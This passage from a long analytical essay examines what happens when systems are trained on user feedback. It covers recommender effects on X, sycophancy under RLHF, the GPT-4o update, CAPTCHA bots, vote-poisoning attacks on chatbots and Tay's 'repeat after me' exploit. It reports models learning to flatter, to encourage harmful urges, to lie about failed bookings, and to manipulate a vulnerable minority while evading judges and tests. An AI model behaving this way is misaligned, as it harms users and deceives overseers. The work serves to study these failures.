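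The accounts people followed help explain the difference. X's ranking promoted conservative content, and people who saw it began to follow conservative activists. People who then switch to the chronological feed still see posts from those accounts. The ranking's effects last because it changed whom people follow, a record of their preferences that also determines what the chronological feed shows.

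This may explain why Meta's experiments found no effects, since they mostly changed or removed ranking for people who had long been using it. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Meta's experiments mainly looked for changes in polarisation, and Gauthier and colleagues didn't find any on X either. The effect on opinions at X was also about the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

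The result on X may not generalise. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default may respond differently to ranking. The conservative direction of the effect may also be specific to X's users, content and ranking rules in 2023.

### Did X's system learn to do this?

The experiments on X are good evidence that ranking can change some opinions and feelings, but they don't show that a system learned to change them. In their experiment, Piccardi and colleagues decided which posts to move, so the result didn't depend on a system learning that hostile posts increase engagement.

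The result also gives little sign that it would have paid. Changing the amount of hostile content had no significant effect on how often people visited, how long they stayed or how much they reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A system trained on engagement might therefore promote politics, and hostility along with it, without benefiting from making people more hostile. (The experiment was too small to exclude modest effects on engagement, and too short to detect any that take months to appear.)

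For X's own ranking, the published code suggests a simpler explanation than learned manipulation. Milli and colleagues reported that the ranking predicted immediate reactions to posts, such as replies. If X trained these predictions only on such reactions, the training did not reward changing someone's politics in a way that increased their engagement weeks later. The ranking could still change people's opinions as a side effect of promoting content they reacted to.

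Selection between versions might provide the longer horizon. If a company keeps the same users on each version for three months and then chooses the version with the most return visits, it rewards any change in those users that increases their visits within that time. A two-week test rewards only faster changes. If the company moved users between versions every day, the version that changed them would no longer get most of the benefit. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy.

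A direct test would randomly assign people to two recommenders that differ only in their training horizon. Researchers would look for cases where the long-horizon recommender gets less engagement at first, changes what people want, and later gets more engagement because of that change. They would also need to rule out harmless explanations, such as the long-horizon recommender showing unfamiliar items to learn what people already like. None of the field experiments described here made that comparison.

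## Flattery and manipulation when user approval is the reward

A chatbot can influence people's reactions more directly than a recommender can, because it writes each answer for one person, who has often just said what they hope to hear. Training that rewards approval makes whatever wins approval more common, whether that is a correct answer, a compliment or a lie the user can't detect. The usual worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is true or useful.

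A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, while return visits and conversation length are implicit. Companies have used both kinds to train chatbots or to choose between versions of them.

### How a slight preference can grow

Developers often turn approval into a reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's ratings or comparisons of answers. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this process, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In that setting, the chance of each answer after training is proportional to

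original chance × e^(reward/*β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. The model originally criticises such plans 90% of the time and flatters the user 10% of the time. Users approve of 60% of the critical answers and 70% of the flattering ones, and the reward is the approval rate. Training then multiplies the ratio of flattery to criticism, which starts at 1/9, by e^(0.1/*β*):

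| Penalty *β* | Ratio multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |

Users have the same mild preference in every row, so a weak preference for flattery in the data doesn't guarantee a weak effect on the model. The same formula would almost eliminate flattery if users slightly preferred criticism. Real training is less predictable, because reward models learn from limited data and the model being trained can exploit their errors.

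### Do people approve of flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and then measured how people reacted to flattering advice. The work appeared in *Science* in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but the results below come from the preprint.

The researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than people did.

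In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a version built to be sycophantic, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest used a version built not to be. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read an answer about a hypothetical conflict, had similar results.

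Each participant saw only one version of the chatbot, so they couldn't compare its advice with the other version's. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and that omission is hard to notice during the conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to use the chatbot again, not whether they did.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how far human preferences explain sycophancy. The researchers, at Meta, graded how strongly answers in three public datasets validated the user, and checked whether people preferred the more validating answer:

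| Dataset | Preferred answer was more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference is weak, and it often appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

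But their results vary widely between datasets. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more validating answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena voters were ordinary users of a website rather than recruited annotators, so they most resemble people pressing thumbs-up in an app. The researchers required only about 100 examples, so the category may be small and the exact figure could be unreliable. Still, it agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found for personal conflicts. Many people seem to like flattery when they are in the wrong in a quarrel, though they probably don't want it about everything.

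### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when harmful behaviour wins approval from some users, whom the paper calls "gameable". Language models simulated the users and rated the answers.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used four kinds of conversation:

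| Conversation | What the simulated user approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about an error | To lie about failed bookings or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
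| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training happens in rounds. In each round, the current model talks to simulated users, and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then apply Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two answers to the same question. The updated model talks to new users, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

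The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and this behaviour became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called this plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory closely. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

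### Why a vulnerable 2% was enough

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot will reward it for encouraging addiction, so Williams and colleagues made most of their simulated therapy users independent-minded and varied the share who were gameable. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why the share can be so small. Suppose that encouraging a harmful urge raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If the model encourages everyone, the average rating changes by

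0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88.

If the model encourages only the gameable users, the average rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. Training therefore favours the selective strategy as long as the model can tell the two groups apart, though a company tracking average satisfaction would barely see the change.

In the main experiment, the model could identify gameable users from background notes like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another experiment, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that instead. When both groups began with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart by their replies, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Half of the users in these follow-up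 experiments were gameable, so the results don't show whether such weak clues would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable.

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving this judge a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The vetoes often helped, but no version clearly worked best. In the booking conversations, instead of learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge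 caught most of the serious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. Training on safety data improved the test scores but didn't fix the therapy behaviour, so a developer who relied on the tests might have thought the problem was solved.

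Reading the model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable way to detect the problem either. When the researchers asked one trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good. They warn that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers.

These experiments don't show how many real users are gameable, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience. Every conversation got a rating, whereas most real users never rate anything. The experiments do show that a model can learn to manipulate gameable users even when they are a small minority, if their approval counts as a reward and the model can identify them. A stronger judge might have caught more of the subtle cases, but Williams and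 colleagues expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective too.

### Longer chats on Chai

Companies have also trained AI models on the reactions of real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The experiment used two kinds of implicit feedback. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting after it, and as unsatisfactory if the user asked for a different one.

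The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions. For each message, the chat model wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. The reward model selected replies but didn't change the chat model's parameters, so this is a mild form of optimisation. Even so, it had large effects in a 30-day test with new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
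|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The activity figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest extra users. We would expect this if some replies make a conversation hard to leave without making people want another chat, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content.

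With more training data, the gain in conversation length reached 51% in one test, and the abstract gives a maximum of 70%. The paper seems unfinished, with an X in place of several numbers, so the exact figures it gives may be unreliable. It doesn't report whether the replies became more flattering or whether the conversations were good for users.

### Meta and the heart button

Meta measured some of the side effects when it trained a chatbot to earn hearts from users. A heart is explicit feedback, like a thumbs-up, because users have to hold down on a message and choose it, though Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it an implicit signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

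Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, with hearts making up 10% of them, and then used its predictions to train a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers kept their weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
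|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 280 more hearts per million messages, a small increase that came with a large loss of helpfulness. The safety score also fell in both trained versions. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

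The unintended increase in "bye" came from how people use hearts, which they often give at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

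Rewarding heart reactions made Meta's chatbot end conversations early, while rewarding continued chat on Chai made conversations longer. A company therefore can't assume that rewarding one of these kinds of approval will have the same effect as rewarding the other.

The heart predictor also did not reliably distinguish factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out examples that trained it to penalise refusals, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. In its later work on AI characters, Meta decided against using such predictors directly in reinforcement learning.

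### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user approval going wrong is the update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory and more recent data.

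Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked as good as those of the A/B test, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the expert testers who had doubts about the model did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The team thought the model was too inclined to validate users and keep conversations going.

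OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

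The March version that OpenAI restored had the same problem. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days, so few of these crises can have been due to it alone, and individual cases can't show how many would have happened anyway. But the cases do show why validating whatever a user says can be dangerous.

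### What OpenAI established about the cause

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it suggested that the new rewards and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

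Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer version, in which OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This may be right, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the results, which would be the best test. They also don't establish how much the changes to memory and data contributed. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

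The new reward may not have been the whole cause, because the March version was already too sycophantic and OpenAI says it introduced the additional thumbs reward in April. However, in its first account, the company also says it generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in teaching its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in another way.

Return visits helped the April version win its A/B test, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had by then become important measures at OpenAI. Neither they nor OpenAI report that return visits served as a reward during training, so the evidence indicates that explicit ratings helped train the model and implicit feedback then helped select it.

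In its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to give them more choice over ChatGPT's personality. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, let some users try models early, and explain even subtle updates.

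### Balancing approval with other rewards

Meta's results suggest that developers can keep learning from approval and limit the damage by giving it less weight. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes and the model lost much less helpfulness, though "bye" still became nearly three times as common. The right weight is hard to know in advance, and OpenAI's main reward stopped controlling sycophancy after changes that had each looked beneficial.

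Other rewards can correct only the faults they detect. A safety reward that penalises dangerous instructions may have no effect on a chatbot that tells someone they were right to stop speaking to their sister. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* therefore proposes a correction to the reward that targets sycophancy directly, and proves that this correction is the best possible in the idealised setting. It cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who found that penalising sycophancy reduces it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, which should stop pointless goodbyes, but they left this for later work.

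Some researchers would rather replace human approval with written rules or AI judges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* presents its analysis as support for this because it traces the problem to people's preferences. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can have the same bias. They trained a small model with a judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with a model trained under rules that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. They had picked values likely to cause this, and when values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Switching to an AI judge therefore helps only if its instructions don't equate kindness with agreement.

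### Waiting for the outcome

People may judge advice better once they know how it turned out. Someone who enjoyed hearing that they were right might feel differently a month later, after losing a friend. A reward based on later outcomes could account for this.

The difficulty is choosing an outcome. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that it also watches return visits. But the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on return visits, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to go back to the sycophantic chatbot. Return visits can have the same bias as a thumbs-up, even though they come later.

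Outcomes outside the chat would be better evidence. In the booking conversations, asking users to rate the chatbot after their travel date would reveal a lie about a ticket that didn't exist. It might not reveal the subtler strategy of talking users out of a trip, because those users would have nothing to discover. These outcomes are also slow to collect and often private. Han and colleagues found that even retention, which companies already record, is much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are.

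Delaying the reward has less evidence behind it than the other main remedies. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to 10 turns, but the training was too unstable to show what a longer horizon does. In recommender simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon increased the system's incentive to change what people wanted. A delayed reward is therefore safer only if the system can't manipulate the later judgement too.

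### Testing for sycophancy before release

Tests for sycophancy have improved since GPT-4o. Many older ones counted any agreement with the user as sycophantic, even if the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test with 3,298 messages and an AI grader that first considers whether the user's claim deserves agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time.

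In a test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. A company that tests its chatbot only in conversations without user details could therefore underestimate how much the chatbot flatters people whose details it has stored.

By 2026, developers can measure general sycophancy fairly well, and OpenAI's lack of a test in April 2025 would be hard to excuse now. Its rival Anthropic already had one in 2022. Narrowly targeted manipulation is much harder to find, because a general test would probably miss a model that behaves badly with only 2% of users. Williams and colleagues suggest examining conversations like those in the training data, especially ones that look suspicious, but outside testers usually can't see them. Even when given such conversations, their AI judges missed many subtle cases.

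A company also has to be willing to lose some approval. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI began letting people choose a friendlier personality. Some users protested when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o completely on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that 100,000 people were still using it every day.

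## Automated, hostile and unrepresentative feedback

Software produces much of the activity on the web, some people deliberately give false answers, and a few very active users can contribute more clicks, votes or viewing time than everyone else combined. Developers who train on these signals can therefore be wrong to assume, as they usually do, that each one comes from a person acting on their own wishes and that these people resemble the whole audience.

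### When a passed test no longer means a person

Software now passes image CAPTCHAs at high rates. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports solving 100% of them, and *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports passing 92.6% of 500 real sessions.

Programs that can solve CAPTCHAs undermine the pairing of a control question with an unknown one. In the original reCAPTCHA, a correct control word was good evidence that a person had typed both words. If a program can pass the control question, its other answer counts as a human vote, and a model trained on the results is partly trained on another model's answers.

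Requiring several visitors to agree doesn't help much when the visitors are copies of one program. Suppose people each misjudge one picture in 20, independently of one another. The chance that three people all give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three copies of a program with the same error rate would all make the same mistakes, so their chance of agreeing on a wrong label is still 1 in 20. The true gap is smaller because real people's errors are not fully independent; a blurred picture can fool everyone. A model trained on the program's labels would learn its mistakes, and a test that used labels from the same source would score those mistakes as correct.

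An operator could look for control questions that people can answer and programs can't, but these are getting harder to find. Even when control questions work, they use up visitors' effort. In the 2008 system, half of the words each visitor typed were there only to test the visitor.

### Clicks and votes by AI agents

*FP-Agent* (2026) cites an estimate that automated programs made up 51% of web traffic in 2024. That figure includes programs that only collect pages, so it doesn't mean half of all recorded clicks are fake. AI browsing agents, which use websites on a person's behalf, are more likely to affect training data. If someone asks an agent to find a good kettle and it opens six search results, the search engine may log six clicks even though the person never saw the titles.

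In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where every user is an AI agent set up by a person with private instructions. They collected 370,737 posts from its first 12 days. They argue that nobody can tell from a single post whether the agent chose what to write or was told exactly what to write, because a hidden instruction could have produced any post. An agent that responds to breaking news faster than a person could instruct it is a partial exception.

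The researchers also trained a click model, a program that predicts what users will choose, on the agents' upvotes. They sorted agents by how established their accounts were, using signs such as a verified email address and a reputation score, then replaced more and more of the established agents in the training data with less established ones. They measured accuracy by how often the model scored an upvoted item above one without an upvote, so guessing would give 0.5. When the less established agents supplied half of the data, accuracy fell by 8.5%, from 0.640 to 0.586, and the model's advantage over guessing fell by almost 40%, from 0.140 to 0.086.

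The experiment doesn't compare agents with people, so it can't show how much agents' clicks would damage an ordinary search engine. It does suggest that developers could protect a model by giving less weight to accounts without a history or a verified owner. However, this would also reduce the influence of real newcomers and people who prefer not to identify themselves.

### Fake plays

Some false feedback is a by-product of fraud. Music services pay royalties according to how often people play a song, so fraudsters upload songs and use software to play them. Deezer, a French streaming service, estimates that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026. These tracks account for 1% to 3% of all plays on Deezer, so their fraudulent plays made up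 at most about 2.6% of the total.

Even a small share of fake plays can mislead a recommender, because they are concentrated on a few accounts and songs. The rule that Hu and colleagues used for television gives a single viewing a confidence of 41. A bot that plays one song 100 times would produce a confidence of 4,001.

Deezer leaves fraudulent plays out of its royalty calculations, but that doesn't by itself remove them from training data. It also keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. This stops fake plays from promoting those tracks, but also penalises those that people chose to hear, since at least 15% of the plays were genuine if at most 85% were fraudulent. Deezer has also begun to delete fully AI-generated tracks that nobody has played for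 six months, and a track is more likely to go unplayed if Deezer never recommends it.

### Could false answers take over reCAPTCHA's vote?

The designers of reCAPTCHA considered an attacker who submits large numbers of false answers. Such an attacker might do more than corrupt the books, because some control words got their answers from earlier visitors. Von Ahn and colleagues judged the attack infeasible. For an unknown word to become a control word, the first three visitors have to give the same answer, and each must also type a different control word correctly. A program that guesses at random from 100,000 words would get all three control words right with probability

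(1/100,000)³ = 1 in 10¹⁵.

This calculation assumes the attackers guess independently. People can read the control words, and they passed reCAPTCHA 96.1% of the time. If three people agreed on a false answer and were given the same unknown word, they would therefore all pass with probability 0.961³, or about 89%.

In 2009, members of Anonymous, a loose online group, were rigging *Time* magazine's poll on the world's most influential person when the magazine added reCAPTCHA, which blocked their automated votes. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), they planned to type each control word correctly and enter the same obscene word for every unknown one. Von Ahn replied that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million CAPTCHAs a week and sent each word to several random users. He said that 200,000 false answers would have no effect and that the group would need at least 100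 times as many.

A rough calculation supports him. The false answers would be 0.05% of the week's total, so the chance that attackers gave all of the first three answers to a word is 0.0005³, or about 1 in 8 billion. At 2.7 answers per word, the service handled perhaps 150 million words a week, so the attackers could expect to give all of the first three answers for about 0.02 words. With 100 times as many false answers, their share would be 5%, and the expected number of such words would rise by a factor of 100³, to about 19,000.

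The system was therefore safe mainly because it was huge and assigned words at random. If a smaller service received a million answers a week, 200,000 false ones would be a fifth of the total and could set the accepted answer for 0.8% of its words. Attackers in 2009 also had to type their answers by hand, but software that passes CAPTCHAs removes that limit. Asking several people about each word also takes more work, since reCAPTCHA needed 2.7 answers for a word that one honest and careful person could have settled.

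Another defence is to limit how much feedback each user can give. In a forum discussion started by Scott C (2009), *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, the reCAPTCHA team advised websites to count votes from each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and to filter out unusually active ones. It also recommended removing suspicious votes only after a delay, so that attackers couldn't work out which votes the site had detected. But a strict limit could block many honest people in an office or university, where everyone may share one address, and an attacker with many addresses could avoid it.

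### Planting false facts in a chatbot

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can plant false information in a chatbot. They simulated the votes and used them to train small open models. In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 training examples promoted a false claim about an invented animal. The model picked the false claim over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random choice would give 50%, so the weaker version stopped the model from favouring the true claim but did not make it clearly favour the false one. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

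Adding ordinary votes did little to weaken the attack. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time without any malicious votes, and 73% of the time with 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the malicious votes all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary votes are mostly about other subjects and so don't counteract them.

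Unlike reCAPTCHA, which showed each word to users chosen at random, a chatbot lets users choose what to ask about. An attacker can therefore pick a subject on which nobody else is voting.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With less training data, the model reverted to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false information. The attack worked better for insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended answers, perhaps because it could already write such code. With a different training method, the reported effect on multiple-choice questions was only 11%. Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial chatbot, and companies may filter votes in ways that would stop the attack.

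Limits per account would be a weak defence here, because an attacker with ten accounts could supply 100 votes even if each account were limited to ten. Control questions wouldn't catch an attacker who rates honestly except on the answers they are targeting. A developer could instead ignore votes on a factual claim until several unrelated users have approved it. This would discard most feedback on unusual questions, where the model may need the most improvement, and it wouldn't correct a false belief that many users share.

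### How much did Tay learn?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of hostile users apparently teaching an AI to be offensive. The company released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler and abused feminists. By then it had sent more than 95,000 tweets, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft had trained Tay on public data and on material by comedians, and intended it to keep learning from its conversations.

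But Tay also had a command that required no learning. If someone wrote "repeat after me", it repeated whatever they wrote next. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used tweets and posts from the message board 4chan to reconstruct what happened. People on 4chan started trying to provoke Tay at about 11:00, and for hours they mostly got laughs. At about 16:50 someone stumbled on the command, and five minutes later instructions for using it appeared on 4chan.

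The blog's author first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated text and reused it in other conversations. After searching for examples and finding none, the author withdrew the claim and concluded that Tay had only repeated the text on request. Some press reports showed offensive tweets with no such request before them, but the pictures seem to have come from the people who had provoked Tay and could easily have left the request out.

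One odd tweet clearly wasn't repetition. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as evidence that Tay had internalised what hostile users taught it. Exploring Possibility Space describes it as a typical garbled sentence from a program drawing on a large collection of text. The tweet fits both explanations, because Tay could have picked up a link between Hitler and atheism from its original training data.

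Better evidence of learning would be a phrase that Tay had never used until hostile users supplied it, and that it later used with someone who hadn't asked for it. The blog reports finding no such case, but it was written without access to Tay's code or training records. The available evidence suggests that the worst tweets were mostly repetition, but how much Tay learned from its users is unknown.

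The distinction affects the remedy. Microsoft could have prevented the repetition by removing one command, with almost no downside. Preventing a chatbot from learning abuse requires filtering or delaying what it learns from, so it adapts more slowly to everyone. Chatbots can learn abuse from users. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose own chatbot began making racist remarks within a day or two of launch, mainly because of one abusive user, and still made some such remarks months later.

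### How 2% of users can outvote the rest

Feedback can be misleading even if people cast every vote honestly. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb that about 90% of people on online platforms only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% contribute most of the material.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and vote for either short or long answers. Twenty of them, or 2%, vote 100 times each, and the other 980 vote once each.

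| | People who prefer short | People who prefer long | Votes for short | Votes for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heavy users | 4 | 16 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 980 other users | 588 | 392 | 588 | 392 |
| Total | 592 | 408 | 988 | 1,992 |

About 59% of the people prefer short answers, but 67% of the votes are for long ones. Collecting votes for another month would give the same result and make it look more certain.

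The developer can fix this by reweighting, here by dividing each vote by the number of votes that person cast. The totals then become 592 for short answers and 408 for long ones. But the heavy users' 2,000 votes now count as only 20, even if each was a careful judgement of a different answer. Reweighting also makes fake accounts more useful to an attacker, because 100 accounts that each vote once have as much influence as 100 people.

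People who never vote are harder to account for. Suppose people over 50 are half the users but cast only 5% of the votes. The developer could count each of their votes 19 times, so that the group's 5% carries as much weight as the other 95% (5 × 19 = 95). This works only if the older people who vote want the same things as the older people who don't. It also makes the result depend heavily on a few individuals, just as a correction for position bias can depend on a few clicks far down the page.

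### People who left and items nobody saw

Weighting the feedback of current users cannot make it represent people who have already left. Suppose 60 of an app's 100 users like a new version and 40 dislike it. If 20 of those who dislike it leave, approval rises to 75% (60 of 80), even though nobody has changed their mind.

A company can avoid this mistake in an A/B test by continuing to count everyone who started in each group. Approval then stays at 60 out of 100. The company has to keep some people on the old version for as long as it wants to measure departures, which delays any improvement for them. The count also doesn't show why people left, and people who have stopped using a service have little reason to answer its surveys.

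Items that nobody has seen need a different remedy, which is to show some of them at random. Suppose a music service has a million songs that it has never recommended and wants 100 plays of each. If it makes 50 million recommendations a day and uses 1% of them for these songs, this will take 200 days. Using 5% would cut this to 40 days, but one recommendation in 20 would be a random song that the listener may well dislike.

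Random exposure also helps spammers. Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to PCWPlus, and giving each 100 trial plays would take 9 million recommendations a day. A service in this position has to reject many songs before any listener hears them, so it can't learn from listeners whether they would have liked the rejected songs.

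## Whether users know, consent and are owed anything

Companies try to filter out bots and spam because feedback from real people is worth money to them. Some critics conclude that the companies owe those people something. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. People's feedback is valuable to the company.
2. Giving it takes effort.
3. The company doesn't tell people what it gains.
4. A company that profits from people's effort without telling them owes them something, such as payment, or at least an explanation and a choice.

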